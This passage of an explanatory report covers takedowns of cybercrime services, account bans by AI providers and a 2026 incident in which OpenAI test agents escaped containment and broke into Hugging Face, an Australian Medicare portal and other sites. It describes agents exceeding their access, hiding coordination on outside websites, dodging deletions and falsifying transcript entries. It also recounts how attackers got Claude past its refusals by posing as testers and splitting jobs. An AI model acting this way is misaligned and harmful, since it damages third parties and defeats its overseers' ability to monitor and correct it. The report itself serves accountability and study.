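Microsoft had identified two men in Britain as the operators and reported them to London's Metropolitan Police in August. Officers arrested the men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud, and released them on bail while the investigation continued. Help Net Security and Roberts date the arrests to 11 September, and Kapko to 18 September. The court acted on 15 September. If the arrests came before that, the operators had no warning from the seizures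 and less chance to destroy evidence.

Either way, the police acted within weeks of Microsoft's report, which is fast compared with the other cases. It helped that the suspects lived in London, where British police could act under British law. Masada still expected imitators, and warned that the model EvilTokens had demonstrated "will not disappear with it."

### YAM Store

Three weeks after announcing the EvilTokens takedown, Microsoft reported an operation against many more accounts and domains. The targets were YAM Store, a Chinese-language marketplace for fraudulently obtained accounts, and two suppliers of phishing tools, CoGUI and Iron Man. ASCII.jp, a Japanese technology site, reports that since January 2026 the three had enabled over a billion malicious messages to more than 75,000 organizations, with about 750 million of the messages aimed at Microsoft's customers.

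The investigation began in late 2025 with a tip from Japan's National Police Agency about scam messages sent to people in Japan. Microsoft and Health-ISAC later got an order from a federal court in southern Florida to seize domains that supported the services. According to Masada's *Disrupting the Service Economy Behind Transnational Cybercrime Operations*, Microsoft separately disabled more than 20,000 accounts linked to YAM Store and blocked over 100,000 domains.

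The 100,000 blocked domains are not comparable with the 2,300 seized from Lumma, because a seized domain stops working for everyone, while a block by Microsoft presumably protects only people who use its email, browser or security software. Microsoft could block so many because blocking does not require a judge's approval.

According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、警察庁と連携しサイバー犯罪基盤を解体 2万件超のアカウント停止* (2026), the sellers got some of their accounts by buying the expired domains of real organizations that had closed, rebuilding the old websites to make the organizations seem active, and applying for cloud accounts in their names. Anyone with enough expired domains could replace 20,000 lost accounts this way, unless Microsoft improved its checks on new customers. Mynavi News adds that the operation reached only part of the criminal network.

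### How long takedowns last

Companies usually publish their announcements within days of a takedown, too early to show whether it lasted. The best research on how long takedowns last concerns DDoS-for-hire sites, also called booters, whose customers pay to flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Police have seized these sites in batches on known dates, and the attacks leave traces that can be counted, so researchers can compare the number of attacks before and after the seizures.

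Many booters send a request to a badly configured server with the victim's address forged as the return address, and the server sends a much larger reply to the victim. Researchers at the University of Cambridge run servers that appear open to this misuse but record who is under attack without adding to the attack.

*Booting the Booters* (2019), by Collier, Thomas, Clayton and Hutchings, used five years of such records, along with attack totals that the booters published. It built a statistical model of how many attacks to expect each week and tested whether the actual number fell below that after a police action. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), by Kopp and colleagues, instead measured traffic at a large internet exchange and two access providers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), by Vu and colleagues, combined several collections of attack records with data on visits to the seized sites.

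| Action | Study | What happened to the sites | What happened to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI seizure of 15 sites, with arrests, December 2018 | Collier and colleagues | The structure of the market changed for good | Down by a third for at least 10 weeks |
| The same | Kopp and colleagues | One soon returned under a new domain | Only a temporary drop in attack traffic |
| International seizure of 48 sites, December 2022 | Vu and colleagues | Over half returned, typically after one day | Down 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most |
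| Seizure of 13 more, May 2023 | Vu and colleagues | All returned, typically after two days | Little effect |

The sites came back almost at once, but Vu and colleagues found that the new domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, even though the sites looked much the same. Some operators gave up, and users wrote on forums that they no longer felt safe. Counting the surviving sites would not have shown these effects, just as counting disabled Trickbot servers revealed little about ransomware.

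The size of the action also mattered. Collier and colleagues found that seizing a single booter had only a brief effect, while closing the main marketplace where booters advertised, on HackForums, reduced attacks for 13 weeks. The forum's owner closed that marketplace himself, without a court order. Highly publicized court cases had no consistent effect.

These studies had no comparable market that the police had left alone, so something else may have caused part of each drop. The imitation servers record only attacks that bounce off other machines. Kopp and colleagues found less traffic going to such machines after the 2018 seizures but no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge result. The police also made arrests and set up fake booter sites to frighten customers, so the figures do not isolate the effect of seizing domains.

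It is uncertain how far the results apply to the companies' cases, because booters sell a cheap service to many young and inexperienced customers, who may be easier to scare off than professional thieves. Lumma recovered within one or two months, which fits the pattern, but Trickbot took somewhat longer. If a service whose operators remain free recovers in about six to ten weeks, five or six lawsuits a year, each against a different target, cannot keep any one of them down. Only measures that can be repeated every week, such as copyright notices or a court monitor, could do that.

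Repeated takedowns may become less effective, however. The second wave of seizures had much less effect than the first, perhaps because it was smaller or because the remaining operators had learned to keep spare domains ready. Much of the lasting damage came from customers losing confidence. An AI agent that copied itself between computers would have no customers, so seizing its domains would disrupt it only until it found new ones.

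## Account shutdowns by cloud and AI providers

Account shutdowns are easier to repeat every week than court-ordered seizures, because a shutdown doesn't need a judge's approval. The hard part is noticing abuse among a huge number of ordinary customers and then finding the abuser's other accounts.

### How a provider finds and closes accounts

*Threat Intelligence*, a page by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, outlines a typical procedure. Automated tools flag suspicious requests, and partners and public reports supply tips. Investigators study what the user was doing and try to identify who is behind it. The company then bans the accounts, improves its filters, and shares its findings with governments and other firms when it considers them relevant.

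Closing one account does little to stop an abuser who has many, so investigators look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists clues such as IP addresses, shared payment methods, and metadata (the technical details that accompany each request). Some accounts also sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. A single clue is weak evidence, since everyone in an office may share an IP address, but several together can be convincing. Other companies that had seen the same users on their own platforms confirmed some of the links.

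A provider that bans an abuser's accounts as it finds them alerts the abuser to the investigation, but waiting until it has found them all lets the abuse continue.

The provider also has to keep evidence. In the United States, a government agency can require it to preserve a customer's records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order, and can renew the request once. But some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. This protects trade secrets and private data, but also abusers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a research platform that used such a service to hide what its users were asking.

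Even without such agreements, some cases provide too little detail to study. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

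The operators used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs on a computer, and connected it to freely available hacking software. A person chose the target. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator needed two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the attack. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators had to check the results, because Claude's reports included passwords that failed and "discoveries" that were already public.

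Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate. A filter that checks each request separately has little reason to block a request to scan a server. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At the peak of the attack, the group sent several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

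The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities. It has not disclosed how many accounts it banned or how long the group had been using them.

The bans only cut the group off from those accounts. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude had created a hidden user account on the victim's system that the attackers could use to return. The group also appeared to have passed its access to other teams. Only the victims could remove these intruders, so the warnings mattered at least as much as the bans. The operators also kept their own software, which they could probably have adapted to another company's model.

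Outsiders can check very little of this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no evidence for its attribution to the Chinese state. It also published no technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. The victims and the authorities may be able to confirm parts of the account. Anthropic has a commercial interest in it, since it argues in the same report that the abilities the attackers used make Claude crucial for defence.

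Parts of Anthropic's September 2026 report are easier to check because it includes technical traces for some cases, and one case overlaps with an investigation Microsoft published in July. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage tampered with hotel WiFi systems so that guests' devices connected to the attackers' servers. The group also used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rewrite it until they no longer recognized it. It automated registering new domains and setting up servers as well. If such automation becomes common, hackers will be able to replace what a takedown removes with much less work.

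### How banned users return

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave AI model access to virologists in countries where the company does not offer its service. Some of the virologists had links to military institutions. Anthropic had blocked a request about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. It also worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' locations.

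The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies with zero data retention. The operator also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

The largest numbers come from distillation, the training of an AI model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the same three. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts of exchanges, each a request and its answer.

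| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

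The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Closing one account would have reduced the traffic by about 0.03%. Anthropic banned an entire pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, whose users had hidden behind home internet connections, throwaway email addresses and virtual payment cards, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

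Moonshot and DeepSeek also continued after Anthropic publicly accused them, apparently on a larger scale. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the traffic could have been even greater without the bans. But the numbers are little evidence that bans alone keep out a well-funded company.

The accusations rest mainly on Anthropic's own data. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's restrictions too. This supports part of Anthropic's account, but both companies compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

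Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. It has also made Claude's answers less useful to copy by showing a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. This can work even against undetected accounts, though some companies found ways to extract the full reasoning.

### Resellers and bulletproof hosts

Much of this traffic passed through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to people who could not get it themselves. Anthropic investigated one account over a grant application for poxvirus research and found that it served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The provider of a resold account sees only one customer and may be unable to tell who sent a given message. Closing the account also cuts off customers who have done nothing harmful, while the rest can move to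 another reseller.

The February report describes a single network that ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. Resellers also use stolen keys, as members of Storm-2139 did. Anthropic's September report describes one criminal campaign in which an attacker used a company's stolen AI key for about three weeks.

A hosting company may rent servers from a larger provider and rent them out to its own customers. If the company is a bulletproof host, meaning one that tolerates abuse by its customers, the larger provider can end the contract. If the host owns its servers, only the data centre or the networks that connect it can cut it off. Governments can ban those firms from doing business with the host. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host that had served the ransomware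 group LockBit. Such sanctions do little if the host can find suppliers in other countries.

### Rules on identifying customers

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report the use of their machines to train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The commerce secretary could exempt some providers and restrict customers from particular countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the proposal with "know your customer" checks in other industries.

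Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* adds that the proposal included audits, warnings about suspicious customers, and civil and criminal penalties. Providers with a good anti-abuse program could apply for an exemption. In i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry asked for clearer guidance on how to qualify and for providers to be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about AI training. That would save work, but a customer who gives a false name may also lie about what the machines are for.

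The proposal does not seem to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as proposed, although the database collected the text in March 2025.

India already has a comparable rule. Since 2022 its national computer emergency response team has required data centres, cloud companies and VPN providers to record customers' verified names, addresses and contact details, and their reasons for renting the service. They must keep these records for at least five years. Several VPN providers removed their servers from India rather than comply, which shows how easily a provider can avoid a national rule. The EU requires registries and registrars to verify domain buyers' details, but that does not identify who rents a server.

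Identity checks would have made some of the abuse more expensive, because 5,000 convincing identities cost more than 5,000 throwaway email addresses. But the American proposal covered rented computers on which customers run their own software, so it probably would not have covered ordinary access to Claude. Criminals also use accounts stolen from real customers, and YAM Store's sellers obtained cloud accounts in the names of defunct organizations.

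### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. Its terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

On 25 September, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The review had found support for "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith, who had compared technology companies to Switzerland eight years earlier, wrote, "Microsoft is not a government or a country. We are a company."

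To protect customers' privacy, Microsoft reached this conclusion using only its own business records, without looking at the recordings. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not get. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that Israeli representatives had an opportunity to show that their use complied with the terms, and the outcome suggests that they did not convince the company.

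Israel's side of the dispute is harder to establish. The military did not respond to the Guardian's question about where the recordings were going. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, a May 2026 article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes the surveillance as intended to fight terrorism and Microsoft's decision as unilateral.

The shutdown may have come too late to affect the recordings. According to a Guardian extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, the unit appeared to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Globes cites estimates that defence units have since moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google. The ministry's contract with Microsoft is due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly want to continue on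 a smaller scale.

Israel had already protected itself against such a shutdown by other providers. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* describes leaked documents about a 2021 contract that forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use violates their terms of service. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that both companies deny evading any legal obligations. Other governments could demand the same clause, which would make the customers with the most power to cause harm the hardest to cut off.

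### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy, which is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, runs a large refinery in Gujarat and more than 6,750 petrol stations in India. The EU sanctioned the company on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara because of those sanctions, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). The suspension began on 28 July, according to Rediff (2025). Nayara lost access to its email and Microsoft Teams.

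Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (The Week, 2025) reports the company's complaint that the decision to suspend services rested "solely on Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions and set a dangerous precedent for India's energy supply. EU law may have required Microsoft to act, but Nayara was an Indian customer, and India does not recognize sanctions that other states impose on their own authority.

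The court asked Microsoft to respond, and the company restored the services on Wednesday morning, before the next hearing. In The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*, a spokesperson said Microsoft was committed to its customers in India and was still in talks with the European side. Nayara claimed the case had ended in its favour. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara withdrew its petition, so the judge never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services. The court allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

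In September, India's technology minister announced that he was switching to Zoho, an Indian maker of office software. He presented this as support for Indian products and did not mention Nayara, though the case gave him a good argument for switching.

### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many European politicians concluded that the US government could use American companies to disable institutions in Europe.

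Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. It acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process. Both versions can be accurate, because one concerns Khan's own account and the other concerns the court as a whole. Neither establishes who decided to disconnect him. If the court removed the account for fear of losing its other Microsoft services, Microsoft did not carry out the shutdown, though the court may have had little choice.

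In April, before the story became public, Microsoft had promised to legally challenge any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. In October, the German press reported that the court would still replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government.

### Safeguards under a contract and under a court order

A customer who loses an account has fewer formal protections than a defendant in one of Microsoft's lawsuits.

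| Safeguard | Shutdown under terms of service | Civil court order |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The provider's staff | A judge |
| Evidence | Whatever the provider finds sufficient | Sworn statements |
| Notice | Often only when the account stops working | After the first order, if it is ex parte |
| Appeal | To the provider, or by suing it | To the court that issued the order, or a higher one |
| Transparency | What the provider chooses to publish | Court papers, once unsealed |
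| Compensation | Usually limited by the contract | A bond, often a small one |

The difference is smaller at the moment of shutdown, because an ex parte order also comes without warning. The Israeli ministry had a chance to respond to Microsoft's findings, but No-IP had no such chance before it lost its domains.

Nayara's case shows that a customer can challenge a shutdown in court despite the contract, but the customer has to bring the case and do without the service in the meantime. A large refiner can hire lawyers within hours, but a programmer whose account a filter has closed by mistake probably can't, and a user who bought access from a reseller has no contract with the provider to enforce. The EU's Digital Services Act helps somewhat, because it generally requires a hosting provider to give the customer reasons when it suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms.

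Companies largely decide how much to disclose. Anthropic publishes threat reports and figures on government requests for data, but it chooses which cases of misuse to describe. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* criticized Microsoft for not disclosing which Israeli services it had suspended and which remained active. Microsoft's final account still refers only to "specified" subscriptions and services.

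Providers could voluntarily adopt some of these safeguards, such as giving reasons for a suspension, keeping the customer's data long enough to restore it, and having someone outside the original investigation decide appeals. GTG-1002 was sending several requests a second, so a hearing before the shutdown would have given it time to break into more organizations. A prompt review afterwards would avoid that risk.

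## How companies handled the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents had left the isolated environment that was supposed to contain them. Nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face, whereas a person chose the targets for the AI agents in the GTG-1002 campaign. The break-in is the closest publicly known case to an AI outbreak, and companies handled most of the response.

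Most of the dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden code. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, including on the systems of companies unconnected to the test. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

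### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face in July. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving messages for each other and using the internet when they weren't allowed to. That month, agents also used other people's exposed passwords and keys to create pages on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test and decided the test could continue.

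On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a new version. The tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board another team had seen in May. The company now admits that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Keeping the tests switched off until it understood how the agents were communicating would probably have prevented the break-in four days later.

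### Hugging Face's containment

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and spread through its systems over the weekend. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An AI tool that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts flagged the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection only to "earlier this week".

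Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It advised its users to replace their access keys as a precaution. It also changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

Hugging Face took these steps without knowing who ran the agents or which model they used. It saw thousands of actions coming from many short-lived machines and concluded that an AI system was carrying out the whole attack. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the break-in as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, with the operator still unknown.

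Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in by using commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that places fewer restrictions on vetted defenders, but victims need that access before an attack.

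Hugging Face's measures protected only Hugging Face. The agents were still running at OpenAI, where they turned to the company's own systems.

### How OpenAI identified its own agents

| Date in July | What OpenAI knew or did | What Hugging Face knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Did not know that its agents were attacking another company | Detected the intruder by the 16th at the latest |
| 16 | Still did not know | Announced that unidentified AI agents had broken in |
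| 17 | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data | Still did not know who ran the agents |
| 19 | Noticed suspicious activity in its own systems and began stopping the test | Still did not know |
| 20 | Found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company | Recognized the credentials and found further matches |
| 21 | Announced that its models were responsible | Was investigating jointly with OpenAI |

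OpenAI discovered the break-in because the agents also attacked its own research systems. An alert about those systems came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Through this routine warning to a possible victim, the two companies learned that they had been investigating the same attack. If Hugging Face had already found the server's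 name when OpenAI called on 17 July, the companies could have identified the agents three days sooner by comparing evidence that day.

OpenAI announced that it was responsible a day after linking its agents to the break-in. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) did not mention the warning signs staff had seen in May and June. At a security conference in August, the company described the agents' earlier messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the technical report then disclosed the missed alerts.

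Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the family of research models by 23 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version still handling a little traffic. The company needed ten days from the first alert to find every running version, even on computers it controlled.

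### Notices to other services

The agents also used computers and accounts at other companies in the attack. At Modal Labs, a cloud provider, they took over a customer's sandbox, an isolated machine for running programs, and routed their traffic to Hugging Face through it. They kept stolen credentials and other files in an account at a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI saved these files as evidence and then arranged for their removal. OpenAI's list of key events does not record when anyone closed the Modal sandbox, so it is unclear how long the agents could have kept using it.

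OpenAI mentioned neither service in its first announcement. Hugging Face mentioned an outside provider in a technical account on 27 July. The next day Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed that the agents had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Modal says the agents did not compromise its own platform.

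OpenAI updated its announcement the same day to say that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The agents had used one of the four as a relay and another for storage, and had only read data in the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly, but did not name them or say when it had told each one.

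### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Two work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment for the assessment. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

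In July, OpenAI said that the agents had broken in to get the test solutions. The researchers corrected this part of the company's first account, concluding that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how the test was scored, because many already had an answer but expected the scoring system to reject it.

The researchers also found that the attack had weakened by the morning of 12 July. Many agents had reached the end of their runs by then, including all the main coordinators they identified, and the others were finding little of use. The decline therefore began a week before OpenAI noticed anything, and probably before Hugging Face did, so it cannot be credited to either company's response.

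The review is much less useful for judging how OpenAI responded. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs from May and everything after the attack. The agreed questions also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the text, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

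The records were difficult to check. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases they noticed were small experiments, but they might have missed better forgeries.

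OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. The public still depends largely on OpenAI to know when its staff learned of each problem. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to also examine what caused the behaviour in training and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts.

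### Incidents that outsiders found

In early September, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, showed that OpenAI agents had also been using a small German programming wiki as a message board, starting in May. Reuters counted over 15,000 edits, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The wiki's administrator began deleting the pages, but the agents kept posting. SecurityWeek reports that they changed the style of their posts to get past the deletions.

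Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told SecurityWeek that the agents had called themselves OpenAI systems and run on Microsoft's cloud for weeks. He said no monitoring had caught them in three months. The cloud customer was a major AI developer that legitimately ran many agents, so even 15,000 edits to a distant website would be hard to pick out.

OpenAI knew that its agents had used a German wiki but kept quiet about it for weeks, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Two days after that article, Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers had identified 12 more websites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

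OpenAI attributed its silence about the wiki posts to how it had classified the two cases. According to SiliconANGLE, it treated the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary security incident, which has an established procedure, and disclosed it within a day. It saw the wiki posts as another example of misalignment, behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, which it had already described in its research. OpenAI conceded that the distinction was becoming harder to maintain and that the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment.

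The distinction between hacking and unexpected model behaviour makes sense inside an AI company, where different teams handle them, but it matters little to a volunteer who has to delete thousands of unwanted pages. OpenAI now brings these cases together on one page, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, and treats security incidents as one possible result of misalignment.

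Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI also described separate incidents in tests that outsiders ran on its models. One of the testers was the British government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the agents internet access.

### The Medicare portal

The longest documented delay involved the Australian government. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website blocked its request for non-public data. The agent then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and copied unpublished figures and internal files. The government believes the agent did not reach any personal data, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a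 otras empresas de IA* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. The break-in took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August (11 August, according to Infobae), after searching the records of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

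At 2.42 a.m., OpenAI emailed the agency's public address for reporting security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability", explained what the model had done and offered a briefing. The agency's staff check that inbox once a day, but they did not notice the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They spent the next working day testing whether the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

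News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. The first 83 passed before OpenAI told anyone in the government: it took roughly 54 days to notice the break-in and about 29 more to send the email. The news then took nine days to move through the government, which shows that a notice can stall if it goes to the wrong place. OpenAI probably made the matter look less urgent by reporting it as a flaw rather than as an intrusion that had already happened.

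Companies have a working practice for reporting software flaws. When OpenAI found on 5 July that its agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, it told the maker, JFrog, the next day. But OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that an agent had used a flaw to break into a government website.

The table compares the cases. Most of the dates come from OpenAI.

| Affected site | Unauthorized access | When OpenAI discovered it | When OpenAI told the owner |
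|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From May | Not stated | Not stated |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 11 or 12 August | 10 September |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Crime statistics database in New South Wales | Not stated | Not stated | Within 48 hours |

*Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the break-in should not have happened. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted its first responses "fell short".

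Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this was why OpenAI quickly notified New South Wales after an agent entered a research database belonging to the state's crime statistics office. If OpenAI's figure is right, the notice came much faster than in the Medicare case. By September, Australia knew of at least four cases in which agents had accessed government sites.

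Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Such a search is useful, but only the developer can do it, so outsiders have to trust the result.

### What governments did

Company staff and the firms they hired carried out all the containment steps that OpenAI and Hugging Face describe. The companies did not need a court order or help from a foreign state, because each was working on its own systems. The first government involvement in these accounts is Hugging Face's report of the break-in to law enforcement, which it had made by 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible.

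Some American states began investigating about a month after OpenAI had shut down the models. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the last week of August, about six weeks after the attack, and that other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The investigations may establish whether OpenAI broke the law.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the EU's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the break-in, presumably because the company used it only internally. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover most of the incidents described here, which happened during training or testing.

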